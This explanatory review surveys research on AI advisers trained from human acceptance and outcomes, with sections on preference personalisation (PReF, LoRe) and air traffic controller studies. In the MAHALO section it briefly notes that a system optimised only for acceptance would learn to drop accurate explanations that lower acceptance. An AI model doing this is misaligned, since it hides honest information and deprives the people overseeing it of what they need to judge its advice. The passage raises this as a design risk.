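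In August 2026, Harvard's engineering school announced results from a larger project with a similar aim, described in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024). Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as yoga or running for somebody who wanted to be more flexible. The system could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button to request one.

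Buçinca and colleagues collected training data by giving 142 people different kinds of help, assigned largely at random. They sorted the answers into 64 situations, defined by things such as the person's knowledge so far and how much they enjoy hard thinking. In each situation, the policy trained for accuracy picks the kind of help that produced the most correct answers. Each person answered 24 questions with help, which gave only about 13 answers for each combination of situation and kind of help.

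The policy nevertheless worked on new people. In experiments with 316 and 964 participants, those using it were more accurate than those who always got a recommendation and an explanation. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports that the people in the first experiment who most enjoyed thinking scored 59% alone and 75% with the adaptive system. The AI's own recommendations were right 71% of the time.

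These results probably overstate what a real system could do. Harvard SEAS says the system considers the AI's confidence, but in the experiments that variable was whether the AI was right. The policy could therefore tend to show correct recommendations and hide incorrect ones, which no real adviser can do reliably. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say it made the experiment easier to interpret.

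They also trained a policy to improve people's later answers without help, because experts may make good decisions with an adviser and still lose skill. This policy led to more learning than the accuracy policy only in the smaller experiment, and only among people who enjoyed thinking less than others did.

### Advice that may be ignored

An adviser trained on outcomes can still do harm if it assumes that people will obey. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study a person who follows each recommendation with probability $\theta$ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway:

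$$\pi_{\text{followed}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{advised}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{usual}}$$

For a single decision, a fixed $\theta$ does not change which advice is best. The trouble comes when one decision depends on another. Suppose a strong drug is worth 10 to a patient if a blood test follows, but −20 without the test, and the usual mild drug is worth 6. A doctor who always obeys should hear "strong drug, then test". If the doctor follows each step with probability $\theta$, that advice is worth

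$$\theta\,[10\theta-20(1-\theta)]+6(1-\theta)$$

At $\theta=0.8$ this is 4.4, which is worse than giving no advice. The strong drug is worth recommending only to doctors who follow more than about 87% of recommendations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare departures can make such advice arbitrarily worse than current practice. They propose choosing the advice that gives the best results at the person's actual $\theta$. If the estimates are right, this cannot do worse than current practice, because the system can always recommend what the person already does.

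The system has to learn $\theta$, most obviously from accept/reject feedback. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) estimates $\theta$ while the system is in use. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, estimate both the chance of acceptance and what the person will do after rejecting a suggestion. They too find that suggesting the best action can leave people worse off than no help, though their test uses a toy environment.

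Some evidence comes from two workplace studies that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite. In the first, at Alibaba's warehouses, software recommended a box for each order. After researchers changed the recommendations that workers would probably have overruled, workers departed from the advice 19.3% less often and packing time fell by 4.5%. In the second, a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, merchants overrode 71% of recommendations. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.8% overall but increased it for products with growing sales. Researchers could distinguish the good overrides from the bad ones by measuring profits, which they could not have done from a log of rejections.

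Some people have the opposite problem and follow advice too readily. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses decisions in which a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if it went against a recommendation. A doctor might fear the consequences of skipping a test that the software recommended, and a judge might fear releasing a defendant it rated as dangerous.

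Suppose a needless test has a loss of 1 and a missed disease has a loss of 4. The doctor should skip the test whenever the risk of disease is at most $1/(1+4)$, or 20%. If missing the disease against the software's advice adds a loss of 5 for the doctor, the threshold falls to $1/(1+4+5)$, or 10%. Patients with a risk between 10% and 20% now get a test they do not need. Anything reassuring the doctor learned by examining them no longer affects the decision. The log contains more acceptances, although the decisions are worse.

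McLaughlin and Spiess propose two changes to the software. It should less often recommend the option that doctors are reluctant to overrule, and it should make no recommendation when it is least certain. Withholding a recommendation gives the doctor less information but leaves them freer to use what they already know. The result is theoretical, and the size of the effect in practice depends on how much people fear blame.

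### Late, missing and disputed outcomes

The usual objection to training on outcomes is that they are hard to get. Modiste learns whether an answer was right as soon as the person gives it, and Cursor collects a new set of accept and reject decisions in under two hours, but a drug meant to prevent hospitalization may take a year to show its effect. If a doctor considers the drug for four patients a month, an adviser that learns only from that doctor's patients will have no complete results in the first year and only 48 after two years.

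Defenders can reply that the system doesn't have to wait. It can train on old cases with known results, as Wolczynski and colleagues propose, or use an early sign such as a blood test result. But old cases may not reflect current treatments, and an early sign can improve without the patient living longer or feeling better.

Waiting doesn't help when the outcome never appears. If the software recommends a biopsy and the doctor rejects the recommendation, the doctor may never find out whether the patient had cancer. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model of this situation by de Véricourt and Gurkan, in which even a rational doctor can fail to learn how good the software is and keep overruling it indefinitely. The missing outcomes also leave gaps in the software's training data.

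Treatment choices are even harder to judge by outcomes, because no one can observe how a patient who got one drug would have done on another. If inexperienced clinicians refer patients because they lack the confidence to start a drug, the records show its results only for other clinicians' patients. Reweighting the records helps only if similar patients sometimes get each treatment. A randomized trial would solve this, but it is ethical only when doctors are unsure which treatment is better. TeamRules avoids the problem by covering only questions such as "does this patient have heart disease?", whose answers don't depend on what the expert decides. Wolczynski and colleagues leave treatment choices to future work.

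People may also disagree about what the right answer is. In the Harvard experiments, one of the researchers, an expert in human movement, decided which exercises were best, so "accuracy" meant agreement with that researcher's judgment. People who agree on the facts may still weigh them differently. With the advice held fixed, TeamRules helps in the three-to-one test only if a missed diagnosis is at least 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital could publish such a threshold for its doctors to debate. That is harder with a system trained on acceptance, because these judgments are implicit in thousands of clicks.

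Some professional preferences cannot be checked against an outcome. An air traffic controller may prefer one of two equally safe turns, and a programmer may prefer one of two equally clear ways to write a function. Training a system only on safety or correctness would not teach it to respect either preference.

The expected-loss formula partly addresses this. If the expert's solution and the software's are equally good, contradicting the expert gains nothing and adds a loss of $\alpha$, so the system doesn't intervene. A system that must recommend something before it has the expert's solution can still use the expert's past decisions to choose among options with equally good outcomes. But it is hard to establish that the outcomes are equal. Collisions between aircraft are so rare that one can almost never tell from a controller's own record whether a preferred margin is slightly less safe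 than another.

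## How many decisions are needed to know one person

Collisions are too rare to train on, but a controller can accept or reject several recommendations in an hour. The number of decisions a system needs depends on what it has to learn, and statistics gives a rough estimate before anyone collects data.

### One preference

The quantity to estimate is the score that the acceptance model turns into a probability, where 0 means 50% acceptance and 2.2 means 90%. If $p$ is the probability of acceptance, each decision carries $p(1-p)$ units of information about the score. (This is Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can pin down a number. It is not the same as bits.) After $n$ decisions about similar recommendations,

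$$\text{standard error}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the logistic curve. Raising the score from 0 to 0.5 raises the acceptance rate from 50% to 62%, which takes fairly few decisions to detect. Raising it from 2.2 to 2.7 raises the rate only from 90% to 94%, which takes many more. The table gives the number of decisions for a standard error of 0.5.

| Acceptance rate | Decisions |
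|---|---|
| 50% | 16 |
| 80% | 25 |
| 90% | 44 |
| 95% | 84 |
| 99% | 404 |

An estimate with a standard error of 0.5 is not very precise. If someone accepts 8 of 16 recommendations, their true acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many decisions, or 64 at a 50% acceptance rate and 178 at 90%. The formula is rough for short logs. Someone who accepts 90% of recommendations has a 35% chance of accepting the first ten in a row, and such a run shows only that the rate is probably high.

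A system whose proposals are usually accepted therefore learns slowly. If its acceptance rate rises from 50% to 95%, it needs about five times as many decisions to measure a preference equally well. Learning is also slow when people reject nearly every proposal. Where clinicians override 96% of alerts, the same measurement takes 104 decisions. A system could learn faster by making proposals with a predicted acceptance rate of about 50%, but the person would then have to reject about half of them.

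A group model reduces the number of decisions needed, especially when people are alike. If people's scores vary around the group average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average alone predicts a new person's score as well as 16 of their own decisions would, so a personal model adds little at first. If the standard deviation is 1, the average predicts only as well as four decisions would.

### What raises the number

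Most systems have to learn more than one preference. If the score is a weighted sum of $d$ features, as in the earlier model of a controller, the average variance of a predicted score is $d/(np(1-p))$, so the number of decisions needed for a given precision grows in proportion to $d$. Learning ten preferences takes about 160 decisions at a 50% acceptance rate and 444 at 90%. A doctor who gets four relevant recommendations a month would need more than nine years to make 444 decisions.

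The number of comparisons needed for a provable guarantee grows faster than this. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound on the loss from imperfect knowledge for a system that chooses its own comparisons. After $N$ comparisons, the bound is proportional to $d/\sqrt{N}$, where $d$ is the number of preferences. Keeping the same guarantee with twice as many preferences therefore takes four times as many comparisons. However, this bound is for the worst case, while the proportional rule is an average.

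Inconsistent answers also raise the number of decisions needed. In the MUFASA simulations, controllers rejected nearly a quarter of the replays of their own solutions. If one answer in five is effectively a coin toss, the system needs 25 decisions instead of 16 for someone who would otherwise accept half the recommendations, and 114 instead of 44 for someone who would otherwise accept 90%. The increase is larger for the second person because rejections carry most of the information when acceptance is high, and more than half of that person's rejections now come from coin tosses. Rejections for lack of time have a similar effect if the system can't identify them.

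Preferences also change. If a doctor's opinion of a drug lasts about a year before new evidence or a bad experience changes it, four patients a month provide 48 decisions in that time. That is just enough to learn one preference at a 90% acceptance rate, but not two. Keeping older decisions would not help much, since they reflect an opinion the doctor no longer holds.

### Learning a few shared dimensions

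The main way to need fewer decisions is to assume that people differ from one another in only a few respects. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, apply this idea to a chatbot's answers. Their method, PReF, gives person $i$ the following reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_i^j\,\phi^j(x,y)$$

Each base function $\phi^j$ scores the answer on one dimension, such as how formal it is, and is the same for everybody. The weight $\lambda_i^j$ is personal, and the weight on formality is negative for someone who dislikes it. The person picks one of two answers, and the acceptance model gives the probability of each choice, treating the second answer as the default option. The method is also a form of matrix factorisation, with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. A neural network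 learns the base functions from many people's choices. For a new person, the system keeps the base functions fixed and estimates only the $J$ weights, using ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

PReF also chooses its questions. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between two answers' scores on the base functions. The system adds up the information from the questions so far,

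$$H=\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,\Delta_s\Delta_s^\top+cI$$

and then asks about the pair with the largest $\Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta$. Here $p_s$ is the predicted probability for question $s$, and $cI$ comes from the penalty. The same kind of expression appears in LinUCB's bonus for uncertainty, but PReF leaves out the predicted reward, because a question during set-up doesn't have to please anybody.

Suppose there are two dimensions, length and formality, and $c=1$. After four questions about length in which each option had close to a 50% chance of being chosen, the entry of $H$ for length is about $1+4\times0.25=2$, while the entry for formality is still 1. The uncertainty is about 0.5 for length and 1 for formality, so the next question is about formality. A language model writes two answers that differ as much as possible in formality and as little as possible in length.

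With 15 questions chosen this way, PReF predicted preferences as well as it did with more than 40 random ones. Sharing the base functions mattered even more, since a separate model for each person needed about 25 times as much data. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that using more than six base functions brought little improvement when each user gave 40 answers.

In most of these tests, language models played the users. In one data set, each of 84 simulated users had two traits, such as liking concise answers. PReF's personalised answers beat the original model's in 77% of comparisons after 5 responses from the user, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. A rival method, VPL, reached 78% after 5 responses and stayed at 80% from 10 onwards.

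Shenfeld and colleagues then tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each made 30 choices between two answers. The system learned each person's preferences from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, volunteers compared a default answer from GPT-4o with a personalised version, and they chose the personalised version 67% of the time. The abstract includes this figure soon after the claim that the method needs only ten responses, but in this test the system learned from 15 responses per volunteer.

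The 95% confidence interval runs from 57.4% to 76.6%, about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, so the benefit probably varied a lot between people. Volunteers compared the personalised answers only with GPT-4o's default answers. If they had also seen answers personalised for somebody else, the test could have shown how much of the benefit came from the individual's preferences and how much from rewriting the answer.

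Fifteen answers are far fewer than the 96 that the proportional rule gives for six preferences at a 50% acceptance rate. This is mainly because PReF only needs the right sign to pick the better of two responses, which is easier than measuring a score to within 0.5. If someone's true score is 2, an estimate with a standard error of 1 has the right sign about 98% of the time, and reaching that standard error for a single preference takes only about ten decisions.

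*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula, $p_i=w_i^\top R(x,y)$, but requires each person's weights to be positive or zero and add up to 1. Each person's reward function is therefore a weighted average of a few typical ones. This constraint leaves fewer possibilities to distinguish, but it also prevents the weights from representing one person as more consistent than another. LoRe learns from whatever comparisons are available and does not select them.

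An advantage of this study is that it includes real people's choices, taken from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people from 75 countries and various chatbots. With about four examples on average from each new person, LoRe predicted 71% of their remaining choices, compared with 61% for a single model of everyone. Four examples can't reveal much about anyone, so the shared reward functions probably explain much of this result.

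The gain was smaller for summaries of Reddit posts, even with 50 examples from each new annotator. When both models had trained on 100 examples from each of 20 other annotators, LoRe predicted 66.2% of the new annotators' choices and the single model predicted 60.0%. Training on 150 examples from each of those 20 closed most of the gap, with LoRe at 66.7% and the single model at 64.3%.

Bose and colleagues also varied the number of examples from new users. LoRe's accuracy rose steadily with more examples in all their data sets, while two rival methods barely improved. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a more recent language model that judges answers on behalf of a particular user. It correctly predicted 59.8% of choices with one earlier comparison from the user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The fourth comparison did not improve accuracy, and the model was still wrong more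 than a quarter of the time.

### Choosing questions and finding similar people

Film recommenders had the same problem long before chatbots, and some of them interviewed new users. In 2002, Rashid and colleagues compared ways to choose which films the site MovieLens should ask a newcomer to rate. Many newcomers haven't seen the films that divide opinion, so they can't rate them, even though those films look like the best choice. In 2011, Golbandi, Koren and Lempel turned the interview into a decision tree, in which "like", "dislike" and "haven't seen it" each lead to a different next film.

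*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) applies a similar approach to screen design. The system weights each earlier user by how closely the new person seems to resemble them. It then picks the comparison that should leave the least uncertainty about those weights, and predicts the new person's choices from a weighted mixture of earlier users' choices.

A few decisions can be enough to know one person if people fall into distinct types. Suppose that half of all controllers accept 88% of recommended right turns and the other half accept 12%. If a new controller accepts the first two, the probability that they belong to the first half is 98%. If the rates were 60% and 40%, it would take more than 30 decisions on average to be 95% sure which half a controller belongs to.

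Borrowing from similar people also introduces error. Suppose a colleague has made 100 decisions at a 50% acceptance rate, and the colleague's true score differs from the new person's by 0.5. Using the colleague's score to estimate the new person's gives a typical error of about 0.54. That is much smaller than the error of 1 from four of the new person's own decisions, but larger than the 0.5 from sixteen.

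Liu and colleagues' bound for grouping users contains this trade-off:

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,\big(1+\hat\gamma\sqrt{N_1}\big)}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

Here $\hat\gamma$ is the maximum apparent difference between two people who share data, $N_1$ is the number of borrowed comparisons that come from people with different preferences, and $\lambda$ is the amount of information about the preference the data cover worst. Raising $\hat\gamma$ increases $\lambda$, but it also increases the term for borrowing from people with different preferences.

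$\lambda$ explains why a long log can still have gaps. If a controller has answered 500 proposals about right turns and three about speed changes, another answer about a right turn adds almost nothing to the weakest part of the model. Liu and colleagues show that when a log is this unbalanced, one well-chosen question can be worth up to $d$ logged decisions.

However, a system needs some initial knowledge to choose its questions well. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli, 2025) cites benchmarks from other fields in which random questions worked better than well-known selection methods when the system had no earlier answers and could ask only a few questions. Many of those methods pick unusual cases, and a model trained on unusual cases then chooses its next questions badly. PReF avoids this because its base functions already describe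 how people tend to differ.

Two papers from October 2026 explore ways to reduce the number of decisions further. *PerSPL* (2026) uses a person's few comparisons to guess how they would judge a pool of unjudged answers. The guesses can help the model generalise, but they contain no new information about the person. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) considers a chatbot that serves users one after another, so that later users can benefit from what it has learned about the whole population. It assumes that all users' choices are equally noisy and that the system knows how noisy they are. Neither assumption is likely to be true of clinicians with different levels of experience.

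### Models of individual controllers

Air traffic control has the most direct evidence on how much data a personal model of an expert needs. Van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Individual-Sensitive Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, recruited twelve university staff and students, none of them a professional controller. Each person did four 20-minute runs with ten conflicts per run. The simulator stored each command with a diagram of the speeds and headings that would keep the aircraft clear of others.

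Three neural networks for each person then learned to predict the type of command (a new heading, a new speed or a direct route), its direction and its size. They trained on the first three runs, about 30 conflicts, and were tested on the fourth. The researchers measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. Plain accuracy would have been misleading, since always predicting "heading" would be 95% accurate for someone who changes the heading 95% of the time. The average coefficients were 0.76 for direction, 0.64 for size and 0.52 for type.

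The personal models beat general ones by 0.08 on average. The largest gain was 0.20, and for two of the twelve people the personal model was no better or slightly worse. Each general model trained on the same number of examples as a personal one, drawn at random from all twelve people. Matching the number of examples is a fair way to test whether people differ, but a real group model could have used everyone's data, about twelve times as much, and might have beaten the personal models.

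People who were more consistent were also easier to predict, with a correlation of 0.75. Part of this may come from how van Rooijen and colleagues defined consistency. For the type and direction of a command, they used the share of a person's commands that were of that person's most common kind. Someone who always turned aircraft left in one kind of traffic and right in another would count as inconsistent, despite following a clear rule.

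The networks scored above 0.95 on the data they had trained on, far higher than on the fourth run, which suggests that 30 conflicts were too few. Even the fourth run was a fairly easy test, because each person had worked through the same traffic once before.

*A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* (Guleria, Tran and colleagues, 2021) used far more data from just two controllers, who solved 612 and 571 conflicts. At van Rooijen and colleagues' pace of 30 conflicts an hour, each controller would need about 20 hours. The controllers could only turn aircraft, not change their height or speed.

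The two controllers left nearly the same distance between aircraft, 8.5 and 8.8 nautical miles, but worked differently. Controller A usually turned the aircraft that was farther from the crossing point. On average, A acted 6.6 minutes before the aircraft would have come too close, while Controller B acted 8.7 minutes before. B also moved aircraft farther off their routes, by an average of 16 nautical miles compared with 11 for A.

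Five models predicted which aircraft the controller would turn, when, by how much, how far the aircraft would leave its route and where it would rejoin. Each prediction became an input to the next. The predicted aircraft matched the controller's choice in 95.1% of conflicts for controller A and 93.7% for controller B. Always picking the farther aircraft would have matched A's choice 71% of the time, and always picking the nearer one would have matched B's 57% of the time.

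These accuracies may be too high. The listed inputs include where the manoeuvre began and the original heading of the aircraft that the controller turned, neither of which a live system would have before the controller acted. The tests also used the same five crossing points as the training. Most errors in predicting which aircraft the controller would turn came when both were about equally far from the crossing point. Controllers seemed to choose at random in those cases, so more data might not remove the errors.

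A follow-up study of eight experienced controllers collected between 30 and 612 conflicts per controller. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) concludes that collecting enough data from every controller would take enormous effort, especially once the models also cover height and speed. It suggests training a group model and then adjusting it to each person. In MAHALO, a European project on AI support for controllers, 36 conflicts per controller proved too few.

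All these models learned from the solutions that people chose, which reveal more than a yes or no. If a controller prefers one of sixteen equally likely solutions, watching them work reveals it at once. A system that proposed the solutions one at a time and received only a yes or no to each would need 8.4 proposals on average to identify it. A system that started with a good guess would need fewer, but learning from accept and reject feedback would probably still take several times as many conflicts as learning from chosen solutions.

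### Why ten answers about style are not enough elsewhere

| Task | What the system learned | Decisions per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot style, simulated users (PReF) | Weights on shared dimensions | 10 | Beat the default answer 83% of the time |
| Chatbot style, 28 volunteers (PReF) | Weights on shared dimensions | 15 | Beat the default answer 67% of the time |
| Chatbot answers, PRISM (LoRe) | A mixture of shared reward functions | About 4 | Predicted 71% of choices (group model 61%) |
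| Reddit summaries (LoRe) | A mixture of shared reward functions | 50 | Predicted 66.7% of choices (group model 64.3%) |
| Air traffic, 12 novices (van Rooijen) | Type, direction and size of a command | About 30 conflicts | Coefficients of 0.52 to 0.76 |
| Air traffic, 2 controllers (Guleria) | Five parts of a turn | 612 and 571 conflicts | Right aircraft 95.1% and 93.7% of the time |

The results use different measures, so the table can't show which method is best. The small numbers of decisions come from chatbots. A preference for short answers applies to almost every question a person asks, so learning it from a few comparisons helps with nearly all of them. But a doctor's willingness to start a heart drug depends on the patient's kidneys, potassium and other medicines, and it does little to predict how the same doctor treats infections.

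PReF's short interview also depends on a large number of earlier comparisons in which many people judged the same pairs of answers. Existing data sets had so little of this overlap that Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to create it. A hospital department with fifteen doctors, who all see different patients, has even less overlap.

A chatbot can also write the pair of answers that would reveal most about a user's preferences, whereas a medical system has to wait for a suitable patient. Practice cases would let the medical system choose what to ask doctors, but doctors may decide differently when no patient is at risk.

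An adviser for controllers also has to be right more often than a chatbot does. If a personalized chatbot has a 67% win rate, its user would have preferred the default answer one time in three, which does little harm. An adviser that misjudged a controller's preferred margin that often would be a nuisance at best.

Extra decisions also reduce only random error. If a doctor avoids a drug because they never learned to start it, 444 decisions will let the system estimate that reluctance precisely, but they won't show whether the drug would have helped the patients.

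## Personalised advice tested on air traffic controllers

Air traffic control is a good setting for testing personalised advice, because many conflicts have several safe solutions. If a controller rejects a safe proposal and then does something equally safe, the two solutions probably differ in style. In a simulator, researchers can also present the same conflict several times, rotating the map so that controllers don't recognise it.

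In *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, Guleria (2024) found that eight controllers' styles differed particularly in the direction and size of the turns they chose. Their choices also depended on how close the conflict was to the edge of their airspace and on which aircraft would reach the crossing point first. Westin and colleagues cite a suggestion that controllers pick up their style from their instructors. If so, a preference may reflect who trained the controller more than which solution works best.

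Software that ignores these habits can be hard to work with even when its solutions are safe. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that optimisation methods often produce paths that meet every constraint but look erratic or robotic to controllers. Such paths are also harder to express in the standard phrases controllers use on the radio, so controllers have a practical reason to reject them, apart from taste.

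### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Researchers in this field call advice conformal if it matches how the individual controller would solve the problem. The European project MUFASA tested conformal advice without building any conflict-solving software. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports early results, and Westin's thesis gives fuller figures.

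Sixteen experienced controllers first solved simulated conflicts by hand, meeting the same conflict four times without knowing it. They later handled the same traffic with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its 512 proposals replayed the controller's own solution, and the rest replayed a colleague's contrasting but also safe solution. Controllers had fifteen seconds to accept or reject each proposal. They said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

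| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

Matching the controller's style raised acceptance by 18 percentage points. The researchers compared matched solutions with ones they had picked for being different from the controller's own, so the result doesn't show how personalised advice compares with optimised advice. Controllers also accepted more than half of the mismatched solutions, which suggests that many were content with any workable answer.

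Difficult traffic raised acceptance almost as much as matching the advice to the controller's style. Controllers accepted 74.6% of proposals in complex scenarios and 57.0% in simple ones. Westin suspects that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, they accepted some proposals in complex traffic because they had little time to look for faults.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

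Controllers rejected 64 of the replays of their own solutions, according to the thesis. TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* gives 61, but 64 agrees with the thesis's other totals. The controllers may have been inconsistent, solving a conflict one way in the first session and preferring another way later. They may also have distrusted automation, or disliked taking advice from anybody.

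We can't tell from the acceptance rates alone which of these explanations is right. Suppose there are two ways to solve a conflict and a controller uses their favourite 76% of the time. A replay of one of their solutions will then match what they would do today about 64% of the time. If they accept every match and 32% of the mismatches, they will accept 75% of their own solutions and 57% of the colleague's, as in MUFASA. The same rates would appear if controllers never changed their minds, but rejected a quarter of the advice that matched their own solution because they disliked being told what to do.

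Westin expected controllers to reject a colleague's solution faster than one of their own, since the mismatch should be more obvious, but they were slower. He thought this was probably because some of the "own" solutions were a poor match. Westin and colleagues later added that some replays of a controller's own solutions were averages of repeated solutions instead of exact copies. A replay also specifies details on which controllers were less consistent, such as the exact heading.

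In their 2015 follow-up with fourteen Swedish controllers, Westin and colleagues tried to test the explanations separately. To look for a dislike of automation, they told five experienced controllers that the advice came from another controller in one session and from software in the other. The five accepted the advice 19 times out of 20, so there was only one rejection that a dislike of automation could explain. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and as more similar to their own solutions. With so few people, this is weak evidence of a bias against automation, and any such bias did not stop them from accepting the advice.

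The consistency test compared each controller's four solutions to the same conflict. Eleven of the fourteen controllers usually made the same choice about whether to turn an aircraft behind the other one or in front of it. The other three did each twice, so making the same choice three times out of four was evidently enough to count as consistent. A controller choosing at random would meet that standard 62.5% of the time, so about nine of the fourteen would be expected to pass by chance. All five experienced controllers passed, but that would also happen by chance about one time in ten.

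Controllers' stated preferences did not always match their behaviour. Seven controllers consistently left aircraft A behind aircraft B, yet none said in the questionnaire that they would take A behind B, and four said they would prefer to take B behind A. A system based on stated preferences would have made different proposals from one that copied behaviour, and controllers might have rejected proposals from either.

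Westin and colleagues concluded that inconsistency or a mistaken definition of each controller's style could explain the rejected replays. Both seem more plausible than a general dislike of advice, because the experienced controllers accepted it readily. But the follow-up was too small to rule out any of these explanations.

It also included a study of nine trainees, who accepted 77.8% of conformal proposals (14 of 18) and 66.7% of those based on a colleague's solutions (12 of 18). If the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 18 points in favour of the colleague's solutions to 40 points in favour of the trainees' own. That range includes both no effect and MUFASA's 18-point effect. The 2015 paper calls the gap much smaller than MUFASA's, and *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016) describes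 it as similar to what earlier studies found, but there were too few decisions to support either description.

### Personal, group and optimised advice

The later MAHALO project used machine learning to generate advice and compared personal advice with advice optimised without reference to the controllers. Westin and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and excluded two because of errors in their data, leaving 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, working through six scenarios six times each. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a system that proposed turns in two of those scenarios.

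The proposals came from a model of the individual controller, a model of the whole group, or a reinforcement learning system trained to keep aircraft apart while adding as little distance as possible. Each kind of advice was shown at three levels of explanation. The lowest level showed only a line marking the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of which speeds and headings would cause a conflict. The highest level also gave a written explanation, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

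The personal models were the weak point because each controller had provided only 36 solutions. That was too few to train a neural network, with only about two examples for each of its sixteen classes of turn. The researchers instead built the personal models by hand from patterns in how each controller had solved the repeated conflicts. They had only six solutions per scenario, and most controllers had varied the aircraft they turned, the direction or the separation. The group models, which pooled controllers' data, worked better. The Italian model used 720 solutions and the Swedish one used 1,296 from both countries, and both performed adequately.

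The controllers' ratings of how much they agreed with the advice gave a different order in each test:

| Angle between the aircraft's paths | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| 68° | Optimised advice rated above personal and group | Personal and optimised advice rated above group |
| 134° | No clear overall difference | Personal and group advice rated above optimised |

In the first Italian scenario, controllers generally accepted the optimised advice unchanged but adjusted the personal advice. They changed the proposed separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles for optimised advice and 1.62 for personal advice. They even rated the optimised advice as closer to how they would have solved the conflict. The hand-built models evidently left out something the controllers cared about. In the Swedish version of this scenario, the average changes were 2.02 miles for optimised advice and 0.70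 for personal advice, although the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

The optimised advice also differed greatly between the two countries, because the researchers had given the learning system different options. In Italy, it aimed for a separation of 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles, depending on the scenario, and appeared 20 seconds into the exercise. In Sweden, it aimed for more than 10 miles and appeared about a minute and a half in, or later. Italian controllers were therefore judging an early, small turn, while Swedish controllers were judging a late one with a wide margin. MAHALO can't establish that either personal or optimised advice is better in general, because neither label describes the same kind of proposal throughout.

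Separation distance explains some of the pattern, since controllers usually preferred optimised advice with a target close to their own usual margin. Seven measures, four scenarios and three levels of explanation give 84 comparisons between controllers closer to the target and those farther from it. Eleven were statistically significant, when about four would be expected by chance. At least one of the eleven showed the opposite effect, so the preference is probably real but inconsistent.

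### When an explanation lowers acceptance

In the first Italian scenario, with the least explanation, controllers whose usual separation was farther from the optimised target agreed with the advice more than those who were closer. With the most explanation, the closer group agreed more, although this difference was not significant. The written explanation gave the target separation, so controllers who wanted a different distance could see the mismatch. With less explanation, they may have agreed because they did not know the target.

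Fuller explanations had no significant overall effect on controllers' responses, but acceptance tended to fall. In the other Italian scenario, agreement with personal and optimised advice fell as the explanation became fuller, while agreement with group advice rose. Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help people judge if advice suits the situation, whether or not they then accept it. In the acceptance model, an explanation changes the person's estimate of the advice's value. A system trained only to raise acceptance would learn to leave out any explanation that lowered this estimate, even an accurate one.

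The project's design guidelines partly overlook this. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) say that highly personalised advice with little explanation brought the greatest benefits, and that explanation is unnecessary as long as the system does the right thing. But controllers need some way to tell whether it does. Advice that resembles a controller's own solution may look right at a glance, and without an explanation the controller is less likely to notice when it is wrong.

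Elsewhere in the guidelines, Cocchioni and colleagues advise against making full personalisation the main objective, because a system that copies one controller could make traffic control less efficient. They recommend aiming for the best solution and adapting it to the individual where this is feasible and appropriate. If the system goes against a controller's preferences, it should be able to explain why it rated its own solution higher. They also want developers to check personalised systems against performance targets, however consistent the controller is.

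### A compromise between style and efficiency

Guleria, Pham and Alam tested a compromise of this kind in 2024. As *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* describes it, their method generates several solutions between the controller's usual one and the one with the shortest travel time. It gives each solution $r$ a score for conformance, $C(r)$, and a score for efficiency, $E(r)$, and combines them:

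$$\text{score}(r)=\lambda\,C(r)+(1-\lambda)\,E(r)$$

The balancing factor $\lambda$ sets how much the controller's style counts towards each solution's total score, and the system proposes the solution with the highest score. It copies the controller's style at $\lambda=1$ and ignores it at $\lambda=0$.

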